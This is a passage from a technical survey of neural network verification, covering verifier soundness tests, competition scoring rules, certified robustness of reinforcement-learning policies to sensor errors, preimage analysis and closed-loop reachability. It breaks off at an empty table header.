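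- If neuron 2 is active, h2 = x1 − x2/2. Adding h1 ≥ x1 + x2/2 and x2 ≥ −1 to the condition, and then substituting for h2, gives 0 ≥ 0.2.

A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. It doesn't need search or the simplex method, so it can be far simpler than the verifier. It can also use exact fractions, writing 1.2 as 6/5. If a bug or rounding error leads Marabou to a wrong conclusion, the proof should fail the check.

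The main drawback of proofs is their length, since every case needs its own contradiction and a hard query can have millions of cases. Zhou and colleagues also point out that proof production is tied to a particular verifier, so it cannot be used to test most other verifiers. A proof about the network in exact arithmetic does not account for rounding in the deployed network, and it applies only if the network file was translated correctly into constraints. Kaulen and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs from every tool.

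### Test sets with known answers

Developers can also look for bugs by running a verifier on queries whose answers they already know. Most benchmarks are poorly suited to this because nobody knows the answers to the hard queries. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query about the vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

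SoundnessBench gets around this by training networks to misclassify planted counterexamples while resisting attacks elsewhere. To keep the counterexamples hidden, Zhou and colleagues stopped pushing the wrong label's score once it led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the planted input easier to find. They also kept the attacks from the last 300 rounds of training; when they used only the newest, no planted counterexample stayed hidden. They mixed in ordinary queries so that developers could not assume every property was false.

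They gave each verifier 100 seconds per query. The table shows how many of the 206 false properties each one reported as proved.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
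| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that both use to compute bounds. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean. The library assumed that each window starts where the previous one ends, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the windows overlapped. The developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their tool works with Gurobi, but they have not found the exact cause.

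A verifier can pass this test and still have serious bugs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave no wrong answers on the transformers, but they also failed to prove any of the ordinary transformer queries. Zhou and colleagues then deliberately added bugs to both tools and tested them on four networks. When they shrank the verifier's input range and bounds, no false proof appeared until the reduction reached at least 26%. When they made the tools skip cases at random, the skip rate had to reach at least 38%. A rounding error would be far too small for this test to detect.

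SAT ReLU is a benchmark whose correct answers are known in advance. Its creator generated 100 logical formulas in 3-SAT form, half of them satisfiable, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. In a counterexample, the second output must be at most 0, which forces every input to be exactly 0 or 1, and the first output must be at least 1, which then requires the formula to be true. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The second output is exactly 0 at any counterexample, so even a small error in a bound could make a verifier miss it.

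In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no mistakes on the SAT ReLU queries. Tsao and Talbot took their nine queries from this set but switched off the attacks that normally look for counterexamples first. α,β-CROWN then reported one false proof on a GPU and two on a CPU. NeuralSAT answered eight queries correctly and crashed on the ninth, while Marabou found six counterexamples and made no errors. Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to rounding, though their experiment does not rule out other bugs. Whatever the cause, a successful attack can hide a fault in the part of the verifier that produces proofs.

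### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but in 2025 the competition's organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the results twice. The first count required the input to violate the property with no tolerance when they ran the network themselves, and the second allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table shows the wrong answers in the regular track, including reported violations without a counterexample.

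| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance raises the counts of wrong answers by admitting more counterexamples, each of which can make another tool's proof count as wrong. SobolBox is a special case because it samples inputs and refines the worst ones by local search. Its answer of "proved" means only that it found no violation, and its developer describes these answers as unsound.

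Some of the extra errors may be correct answers to a slightly different question, because a tolerance changes the property being checked. If the constant in the braking policy were 1.0000005, the minimum margin over the square would be 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the property would be true. But a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the inputs would also admit the point (1, −1.000001), just outside the square, where the margin is negative. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would be defensible.

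Ladner and colleagues changed the rules in 2026 for this reason. The input must now lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network on this input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and a CPU. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and can show that another tool's proof is wrong. If the outputs violate it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the result against other tools. With a constant of 1.00005, for example, the organisers would penalise neither a tool that returned (1, −1) nor a tool that proved the property.

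The new rules make the decisions repeatable, but the reference run also involves rounding, so a different version of the software could still change the status of a counterexample very close to the boundary.

### Large and small margins

Rounding error can make a "proved" answer wrong only if it is at least as large as the minimum margin. The braking policy's minimum margin is 0.2, and rounding in single precision changes the difference between its scores by less than 10⁻⁶. So if the verifier has no bug, the policy will brake throughout the square on any normal single-precision implementation, whatever the order of its additions. Even with bfloat16, which keeps only two or three digits, the error would be a few hundredths at most.

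To guard against rounding error, proving that the margin exceeds a positive threshold, such as 0.01, is safer than proving that it exceeds zero. No threshold is safe for every network, because very large weights can make the rounding error larger than any threshold, as the network built by Zombori and colleagues shows. The user therefore needs an estimate of the error for the network being verified. A large margin also does not protect against bugs in the verifier, but checking the proof or running a second verifier with independent code can help.

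When the minimum margin is close to zero, a "proved" result applies only to the idealised network, and the user should treat the deployed policy's choice as undecided. This is common in searches for the largest safe ε, because the search ends where the margin approaches zero. For the braking policy, an exact method could certify a radius of 1.19999999, where the minimum margin is only 10⁻⁸. A radius of 1.19 is only slightly smaller and leaves a margin of 0.01.

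## Checking a policy's decision at one state

Each query to a verifier covers one set of inputs. People who deploy a policy usually want to know something broader, such as how often a sensor error could change its action. A policy verifier is a program that turns such a question into queries for a verifier and combines the results. The simplest kind checks single decisions and ignores what happens afterwards. This approach, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification, is the most mature way of verifying policies and needs no model of the system that the policy controls.

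### From sensor errors to queries

A policy verifier for single decisions works through a loop:

1. It picks a state, often one that the policy visited in a test run.
2. It builds a perturbation set around that state from the known sensor errors.
3. It runs the policy to find the chosen action and writes one margin query for each rival.
4. It calls the verifier. If every margin stays positive, the decision is certified. A single counterexample shows that it isn't robust, and otherwise the decision remains undecided.
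5. After the last state, it reports the share of certified decisions.

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) presents the third and fourth steps in this form. With five possible actions, each state takes four queries, so checking 1,000 states takes 4,000 queries.

In the second step, a single ε rarely suits every input of a policy. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give each coordinate its own limit εᵢ, which is zero for a quantity that the policy knows exactly. This hardly changes the calculation. The lower bound from bound propagation becomes

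A·s + d − (ε₁|A₁| + ε₂|A₂| + … + εₙ|Aₙ|).

Sensor datasheets usually give a standard deviation σ instead of a hard limit. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to 2σ, which covers about 95% of normally distributed errors in one sensor. With five independent sensors, however, all five errors stay within 2σ only about 79% of the time, and covering 95% of cases would require an ε of about 2.6σ for each sensor.

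In a simulator, the true state is known, and the box around it contains the possible observations. A robot in operation has only an observation, so the box around the observation contains the possible true states. The query is the same in both cases. If the verifier certifies the decision, the robot takes the action it would have taken with perfect sensors.

The certified share is a lower bound on the share of robust decisions, because some undecided ones may be robust too. It also covers only the sampled states. Similarly, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) avoids the common term "certified defense" for training methods based on verifier bounds, because such training gives no certificate for unchecked inputs.

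### Certified radii of the braking policy

The policy verifier can search for each decision's certified radius, the largest ε for which it can prove the decision robust, instead of checking a single ε. For the braking policy at (0, 0), the radius is 0.8 with intervals, 0.96 with the best slope and 1.2 with an exact method.

The radius depends on the state as well as the method. The policy brakes at all four states in this table:

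| State | Margin without error | Radius, intervals | Radius, best slopes | Radius, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| (1, 0) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.2 |
| (0, −1) | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With sensor errors of up to 0.45, intervals certify two of the four decisions and the other methods certify three. With errors of up to 1, only the exact method certifies any, and it certifies two. A low share of certified decisions can therefore result from loose bounds as well as from a fragile policy.

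At (1, −1), both neurons stay active for every ε below 1/3, so bound propagation gives the exact radius, while interval arithmetic gives only a third of that radius.

### Continuous controls and action values

When a policy outputs a torque or a steering angle, there are no alternative actions to compare, so the policy verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on each output and reports how far the control signal can move. This takes two queries per output. Suppose the braking policy's margin were itself a braking force. At (0, 0) the force is 1.2, and with errors of up to 1 it can range from 0.2 to 2.2. Intervals give a wider range, from −0.3 to 2.7. An engineer has to decide whether a change of 1 in the force is acceptable.

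*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) applies this kind of check to a robot's navigation policy after training. Its verifier, POLAR, approximates the network with polynomials and bounds the approximation error with an interval. These errors accumulate in larger networks, so the researchers kept their policy network small. They summarise the results as a safety rate, which measures how robust the policy is to bounded observation errors.

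In other networks, each output is an action value, which estimates the total future reward after taking that action. The size of a margin is then meaningful because it estimates how much reward the policy would lose by taking the rival action. If two actions have nearly equal values, a tiny error can change which one the policy takes, with almost no loss of reward. Counting such a change as a failure makes the policy look worse than it is.

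### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

A user can set aside a classifier's answer if a verifier cannot certify it, but a robot still has to act. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) therefore uses the bounds to choose the action. Its method, CARRL, computes a lower bound on each action's value over all the possible true states and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

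Suppose the braking policy's scores are action values, its observation is (1, −1.4), and each coordinate may be off by up to 0.4. Braking scores 1.5 and continuing scores 1.7, so the ordinary policy continues. But z1 can fall below zero, which lowers the value of braking to 1.2, and z2 can fall to 1.1, which lowers the value of continuing to 1.1, so braking has the better worst case.

Loose bounds can lead CARRL to choose the wrong action. CARRL uses Fast-Lin, which would give neuron 1 a lower line with a slope of 0.75. The guaranteed value of braking would then be only 0.975, so CARRL would continue instead of braking. Everett and colleagues' guarantee that CARRL chooses the best worst-case action holds only if the bounds rank the actions in the same order as the exact minima.

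The bounds on the actions' estimated values also limit how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the true state. This limit is the highest upper bound of any action minus the chosen action's lower bound. For braking in this example, with exact bounds, it is 2.3 − 1.2 = 1.1. The largest gap at any single state is 0.6, because the two extremes occur at different states. A margin query would give 0.6. Either way, the guarantee covers the network's estimates, which may differ from the reward the robot gets.

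Both papers tested CARRL on a simulated robot that had to pass a pedestrian. The robot moved at 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of heading. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.25 for a collision. The network had two layers of 64 neurons, and only the pedestrian's observed position contained errors. A larger ε reduced collisions under both random noise and attacks. But in the 2019 tests, the reward fell sharply above ε = 0.1, because the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues suspect that such large boxes contain states far from the training data, where the value estimates are poor. Even with perfect estimates, a robot could freeze if every action might lead to a collision.

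The second task was cartpole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps:

| Test | No errors | Errors, ordinary policy | Errors, CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise up to 0.25 (2019) | 199 | 141 | 180 |
| Attack up to 0.075 (2020) | 200 | 105 | 200 |

These attacks target the ordinary rule of choosing the action with the highest score, so they do not show how CARRL would perform against an attacker who knows that it uses a different rule.

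The method is fast enough to run while a robot moves. On one processor, computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds for cartpole and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds for the pedestrian task. When Everett and colleagues used the slower but tighter linear-programming bounds in the pedestrian task, the robot chose the same action more than 99% of the time for ε below 0.1. Tighter bounds matter less here than in a proof because CARRL only has to rank the actions correctly.

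### Training with a verifier's bounds

Training can also use the bounds, so that more of the policy's decisions are robust in the first place. Zhang and colleagues did this in their 2020 work on perturbed observations. For action-value networks, they add a penalty at each sampled state, equal to

max(−smallest margin over B(s), −c),

where c is a small positive constant. The penalty falls as the smallest margin grows and stops falling once the margin reaches c. Computing the exact margin at every training step would take too long, so they use the lower bound from auto_LiRPA. This can only overstate the penalty, so reducing it also limits the true worst case.

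The method was tested on Atari games, in which the policy's input is the screen. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 1/255. The rewards in the table are averages over 50 games, and the last column gives the share of decisions that no such change can alter.

| Game | Ordinary training | Ordinary, attacked | With bounds | With bounds, attacked | Certified, with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
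| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

In these games, the verifier certified none of the ordinary policies' decisions. In a fourth game, RoadRunner, the policy trained with bounds scored about 44,700 with or without attacks, but the verifier certified only 47.5% of its decisions. Some of the uncertified decisions may be robust but have bounds too loose to certify them, and some may switch between actions of similar value.

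Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with PGD attacks instead of the bounds. In Pong, the resulting policy scored 21 under attack, the same as the policy trained with bounds. The verifier certified decisions by the Pong policy trained with bounds, but none by the policies trained with PGD attacks, in Pong or any other game.

In the Pong games, no allowed change to the screen can alter any of the policy's actions, so the reward is guaranteed too. This argument fails if even one decision is uncertified, because a different action can lead to unchecked states. Zhang and colleagues consider a certified reward impossible for most tasks.

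Another of their theorems relates changes in the action to the loss of reward. Let D be the largest change in action probabilities that a perturbation can cause at any state, γ the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less, and R the largest possible reward per step. The loss of expected reward is then at most

2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²)·R·D.

The theorem supports the penalty but rarely gives a useful bound. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005. For a policy that always takes the top-scoring action, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useful only if no perturbation changes any action.

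For continuous controls, the penalty limits how far the action can move. On a simulated humanoid, attacks cut the reward of an ordinary policy from 5,271 to 884. Training with bounds gave a reward of 6,401 without attacks and 4,690 with them. A version that used gradient steps to search for bad perturbations did better, with 6,624 without attacks and 6,074 with them. It also withstood attacks better on the other two walking and hopping tasks in that comparison. The bounds allow proofs, but training with them does not always give the highest reward under attack.

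Oikarinen and colleagues improved on this with RADIAL. For each rival action, it computes how far the rival's upper bound exceeds the chosen action's lower bound, plus a safety gap. It then multiplies this total by the difference between the two action values, so near-ties add almost no penalty. RADIAL uses only interval bounds, so training takes 2 to 10 times less computation than with Zhang and colleagues' method. The trained policies resisted perturbations up to five times as strong as earlier work could handle.

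The same team proposed Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a stress test that takes little compute. At every step, it uses the bounds to list the actions that a perturbation might cause, then takes the worst one. This estimates the reward under the strongest attack but does not bound it, because the action that looks worst at one step may not lead to the lowest total reward.

Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a second network to choose the perturbations, which gave a much stronger attack than earlier ones. Alternating between training the policy and training this attacker made the policy more robust, and policies with memory could be more robust still. Policies from earlier papers may earn lower rewards under a stronger attack, but the attack cannot change a certified decision.

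*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains action-value networks to enlarge a different kind of certified radius, based on randomised smoothing. This technique adds random noise to the observations and derives a guarantee on the expected reward. The paper describes a trade-off between the size of the radius and the reward guaranteed within it.

### Finding every input that leads to an action

A counterexample is a single point, and it gives no idea of how much of the input set is affected. If the braking policy's inputs run from −2 to 2, a verifier might return (1, −2) as a state where it continues. In fact, the policy continues at every state in that square with

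x2 < −1.2 and x1 > 1.2 + x2/2.

This region takes up 8% of the square. An engineer could collect more training data there or switch to a backup controller whenever the observation falls inside it.

Computing such a region is called preimage analysis, or enumeration. An exact method can use branch and bound, but it must continue after the first counterexample. It saves every case in which all inputs lead to the action, discards every case in which none do, and splits the rest. The problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so exact answers are practical only for small networks.

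Approximate methods cover most of the region with boxes. For the braking policy, one box with x1 from 0.6 to 2 and x2 from −2 to −1.2 covers 87.5% of the region. Adding more boxes could cover more of the remaining triangle, but never all of it, because one edge is slanted.

Three approximate methods differ mainly in what they guarantee. PREMAP uses linear bounds, so every point in its boxes leads to the chosen action. The other two rely on sampling and may include some points that lead to a different action. ε-ProVe repeatedly splits the input set, like a single decision tree, which can produce thousands of small boxes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* introduced RF-ProVe, which trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 sampled inputs. Each leaf of a tree is a box, and RF-ProVe considers the boxes in which every sample leads to the chosen action.

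RF-ProVe then makes sure that each box contains enough samples, drawing new ones if necessary. To show with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of a box is wrong, it needs

n = ln(0.001)/ln(0.995) ≈ 1,379

samples, all of which must lead to the action. If more than 0.5% of the box were wrong, the chance of this would be below 0.995ⁿ, or 0.1%. The check matters in practice. Without it, the error in a moon-landing task rose from 0.3% to 3.5%. The confidence level applies to each box separately, so the confidence that all the boxes in an answer meet the limit is lower.

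Marzari and colleagues include the following results in their 2026 survey. The numbers of boxes come from the RF-ProVe paper.

| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
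| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

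VCAS is a collision avoidance system that advises aircraft to climb or descend, and in Dubins rejoin an aircraft has to join a formation. The methods stopped once they reached a target coverage, which was 75% for cartpole and the lunar lander and 90% for VCAS and Dubins rejoin. Only RF-ProVe reached the target on Dubins rejoin, where ε-ProVe ran into memory problems.

The survey describes the coverage as that of the unsafe region, but the queries are only about where the policy takes a given action, which need not be unsafe. Even boxes that cover 90% of an unsafe region would make an unreliable warning system, because an observation outside them may still be unsafe. A sound method such as PREMAP is more useful for covering the region where the policy acts safely. Even if its boxes cover only part of that region, every observation inside them is safe, and a backup controller can handle the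 rest. Another option is to compute a set that contains all the unsafe inputs, along with some safe ones.

### Verifiers compared on policy tasks

Marzari and colleagues also compared how long verifiers took to check whether policies for ACAS Xu, Dubins rejoin, cartpole and the lunar lander are robust to sensor noise. Each policy uses a fully connected ReLU network to choose among a few actions.

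On one ACAS Xu property, many tools took similar amounts of time. They differed more on the other tasks, where bound propagation methods outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, another tool that combines linear bounds with splitting, scaled well on both the ACAS Xu property and the other tasks. The number of queries matters because a policy verifier may have to check thousands of states, so a few extra seconds for each add up to hours.

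The comparison uses tools from the 2023 competition and leaves out vision and memory, so it is of little help in choosing a tool for a camera-based policy today. The survey recommends solvers based on Reluplex for finding a counterexample to debug with, and relaxation-based or sampling methods for repeated checks over many states. Enumeration is suited to finding where a policy fails and how large the affected region is.

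### Robust policies that choose badly

A policy can be perfectly robust and still perform poorly. For example, a policy that always brakes has an unlimited certified radius, but it can't drive a car to its destination. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which an attacker can make any state look like any other. The policy that is best without attacks gets a total reward of 100 when there are none and 0 when it is attacked. A policy that picks its actions at random gets 50, half the maximum, in both cases because its actions don't depend on what it observes.

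The certified share alone is not enough to judge a policy, because a certified decision can still be a bad one. For classifiers, researchers count only the images that the network labels correctly. Everett and colleagues point out that a policy's decisions have no such labels, since the quality of an action depends on its effect on the system. Researchers therefore usually report the reward alongside the certified share. In Freeway, for instance, the policy trained with bounds was fully certified but scored 30 points instead of 34.

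A better remedy, when possible, is to replace the robustness condition with a safety condition, as in the example of the robot with an obstacle ahead. But someone has to specify which actions are unsafe in which states, which is easy when a collision is one step away and much harder when the harm comes many decisions later.

### Sensor errors that do not fit a box

A box of independent errors can be too large or too small. It is too large when the errors are linked. Suppose both inputs of the braking policy come from one sensor with an unknown offset t, so that at (0, 0) it observes (t, t). The margin is then 1.2 + t for a positive offset and 1.2 for a negative one, so no offset can make the policy continue. The box with ε = 1 also contains (1, −1), where the margin is 0.2, although this sensor cannot produce that observation. Certificates for the box remain valid, but the policy verifier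 may reject decisions that are safe in practice.

The box is too small if real errors fall outside it, because its certificates do not cover those errors. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested policies on images with changed brightness or contrast, rotation, or compression-like artefacts. Ordinary policies often performed better on these images than policies trained by Zhang and colleagues' method or by RADIAL. This is consistent with the certificates, which cover only tiny changes to each pixel, but it shows that robustness inside the box does not guarantee robustness to changes that a camera is likely to encounter.

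Verifiers can also check sets of images other than a box of independent pixel errors. If a change in brightness adds the same amount b to every pixel, an extra layer at the front of the network can compute the image from b. The query then has one varying input instead of thousands, and can cover much larger changes. Oikarinen and colleagues say that their training method extends to rotations and colour changes in a similar way. Rotation is harder to bound than brightness because the pixel values do not change linearly with the angle. No certificate covers errors that the set's designers did not model, such as dirt on the lens.

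## Following a policy over many steps

A certificate covers one decision over one perturbation set. Acting on that decision moves the system into a new state, where the policy has to choose again, and the certificate does not cover the new choice. To check a whole run, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop, meaning the policy together with the system it controls.

With continuous controls, small errors can also add up. Suppose the state x should stay near 0, the next state is x + u, and the policy applies u = −1.5y, where y is the observed value of x and may be off by up to ε. The error changes each control by at most 1.5ε. But with an observation error e, the next state is −0.5x − 1.5e, so errors that alternate between ε and −ε eventually swing the state between almost 3ε and −3ε, while a constant error of ε eventually shifts it by only ε. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can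 be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run.

Short test runs can miss instability. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) trained policies to balance a pole on a cart. Many policies earned a perfect reward in the training environment but became unstable when the simulation ran for longer.

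### One box after another

If f describes the dynamics and π is the policy, each state determines the next:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)).

The reachable set after t steps contains every state that the closed loop can be in at that time. Its exact shape soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the policy verifier encloses it in a simpler set, often a box:

1. It starts with a box that contains every possible initial state.
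2. It widens the box by the sensor error to cover every possible observation, and the verifier bounds the policy's control over these observations.
3. It passes these bounds through the dynamics and adds any disturbance, such as wind.
4. It encloses the resulting states in a new box.
5. It checks whether the new box overlaps an unsafe region. If not, it repeats the procedure from the new box.

If none of the first T boxes overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for T steps. An overlap does not prove that the policy is unsafe, because the box may contain states that the system never reaches.

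When the policy chooses among a few actions, the second step becomes a set of margin queries. Suppose the braking policy's input may be any state in the square from −1 to 1. Every margin is positive there, so the policy always brakes and the policy verifier only has to follow what happens after braking. If the policy chose "continue" in some of these states, the verifier would have to follow both actions, and the number of branches could double at every step.

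### Policy and dynamics as one function

The enclosures can grow even when the system is converging. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the control is u = −0.5x and the next state is x + u. A verifier that bounds the policy separately finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. But x + u can only equal 1.5 if x is 1 and u is 0.5, and at x = 1 the policy applies −0.5. Treating the policy and dynamics as one function gives x + u = 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

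| Step | Half-width, bounded separately | Half-width, bounded together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 0.125 |

After three steps, the separate calculation gives a range 27 times too wide. Each loose box is the input set for the next step, so the looseness compounds, as Everett notes.

A ReLU network could compute the same control as −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). Both neurons are unstable between −1 and 1, so the result depends on the slope α of their lower lines. Linear bounds put the next state between

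(0.75 − 0.5α)x − 0.25 and (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

Slope 0 gives the tightest bounds on the control, from −0.5 to 0.5, but only bounds the next state between −1 and 1. Slope 1 gives looser bounds on the control, from −1 to 1, but gives the exact range for the next state. The verifier should therefore optimise the slopes for the next state rather than the control, which it can do if it receives the policy and the dynamics as a single computation graph. Li and colleagues set up the problem this way for α,β-CROWN. The dynamics in that graph may be a neural network trained on data.

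Boxes also lose information when coordinates depend on each other. If the dynamics rotate a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, a square becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight steps, the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide. Enclosures with slanted sides can avoid this, though each extra side needs its own calculation.

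### Splitting the starting set

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) measured how much these choices matter. Its method, Reach-LP, starts with CROWN's upper and lower linear bounds on the control. To find the highest value of a state coordinate, it uses the upper bound if more control raises that coordinate and the lower bound if more control reduces it. Substituting this bound into linear dynamics leaves a linear function of the current state. If the current states form a box, a formula like CROWN's then gives the function's maximum without an optimiser.

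In the test system, the control accelerates an object described by its position and velocity. The policy had learned from 2,420 examples of a conventional controller. The error in the table is how far the enclosures extend beyond the states reached in sampled runs.

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, policy and dynamics separate | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Intervals with splitting, policy and dynamics separate | 0.89 s | 70,218 |
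| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, starting set split into 16 | 0.26 s | 34 |
| Semidefinite programming | 43 s | 207 |
| Semidefinite programming with splitting | 670 s | 12 |

Bounding the policy and dynamics together reduced the error by a factor of about 400 without extra computation. Splitting the starting set reduced it by a further factor of 47. With splitting, Reach-LP was also about 160 times as fast as semidefinite programming without splitting, and had a sixth of the error.

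A uniform grid wastes time on pieces that already have tight enclosures. Everett and colleagues therefore also describe a method that simulates some runs and then repeatedly halves the piece whose enclosure extends furthest beyond the simulated states. The simulations only decide where to split, so they cannot make the result unsound. As with any splitting of inputs, the number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, of which a quadrotor has 12.

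Reach-LP needs a known linear model of the system and limits on the sensor noise and disturbances, but not their probability distributions. An extension uses semidefinite programming to handle polynomial dynamics. Clipping a control to its physical limits is equivalent to adding two ReLUs to the network. The lines that bound these ReLUs from below must have slope 0, or the computed bounds could include controls beyond the limits.

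The same tools can work backwards from a goal. A ReLU has no inverse, since an output of 0 could come from any negative input. Everett and colleagues therefore first ignore the network and find a box of states from which some allowed control would reach the goal in one step. They then bound the policy over this box and keep the states for which every control within the bounds reaches the goal. These states are certain to reach it, but others may too. If the target is an obstacle instead of a goal, the method finds states that are certain to lead to a collision. The remaining states could still lead to one, so proving that a state is safe requires showing that it lies outside a set containing every state that could lead to a collision.

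### Perturbations that never stop

Step-by-step enclosures cover only the steps that the policy verifier computes. Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who can distort the observations at every step, without a time limit. They looked for a range that the system can never leave, whatever distortions the attacker chooses.

In the example with u = −0.5y, suppose the observation has an error e of size at most ε and the state x is currently between −r and r. The next state is 0.5x − 0.5e, so its size is at most 0.5r + 0.5ε. This is no larger than r as long as r is at least ε, so a system that starts at 0 stays between −ε and ε forever.

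For a neural network, the search for such a range goes through these steps:

1. Guess a range for the observations.
2. Use a verifier to bound the control over that range.
3. Use a linear model of the system to calculate how large the observations can become under any sequence of such controls and distortions.
4. If the result lies within the guess, stop with a proof. Otherwise, enlarge the guess and try again, unless it already exceeds the safety limits.

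This fails for a system that is unstable without control, such as a pole on a cart, if the calculation treats the control as an arbitrary signal of limited size. Wang and colleagues therefore split the policy into a linear part and a remainder. They include the linear part, which keeps the pole upright, in the model of the system, so the verifier only has to bound the remainder.

The method was tested on a small cart-pole policy with 16 neurons per hidden layer, with errors only in the measured angle of the pole. It certified that the pole would stay within 0.7 degrees of upright for measurement errors of up to about 0.074 degrees. That was 5.3 times the error certified by a standard method from control theory, which uses only a limit on how fast the policy's output can change.

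The tests also show that random simulation can badly underestimate the risk. With random errors of up to 0.07 degrees, the pole never tilted by more than 0.073 degrees in a million steps. An attack with errors of the same size tilted it by 0.44 degrees within 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds. The attack set the sign of the error at each step to push the final angle as far as possible, which made the pole resonate, much as the alternating errors did in the example above.

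These comparisons used a linear approximation of the cart and pole. A guarantee for the real system also needs a bound on the approximation's error. Wang and colleagues estimated such a bound from 100 short simulations with random controls and certified almost as much as with the true linear model. But their estimate comes from resampling the data, so it is likely, but not certain, to cover the error.

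### Closed-loop tools in 2026

Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their tools each year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that does not rank them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results for neural network controllers, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. Physical systems keep changing between control updates, so the tools must also enclose the solutions of differential equations. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the policy with Taylor models of the physics. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains its error, and the polynomial represents how later states depend on the initial one.

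The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove a selection of the properties.

| Property | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
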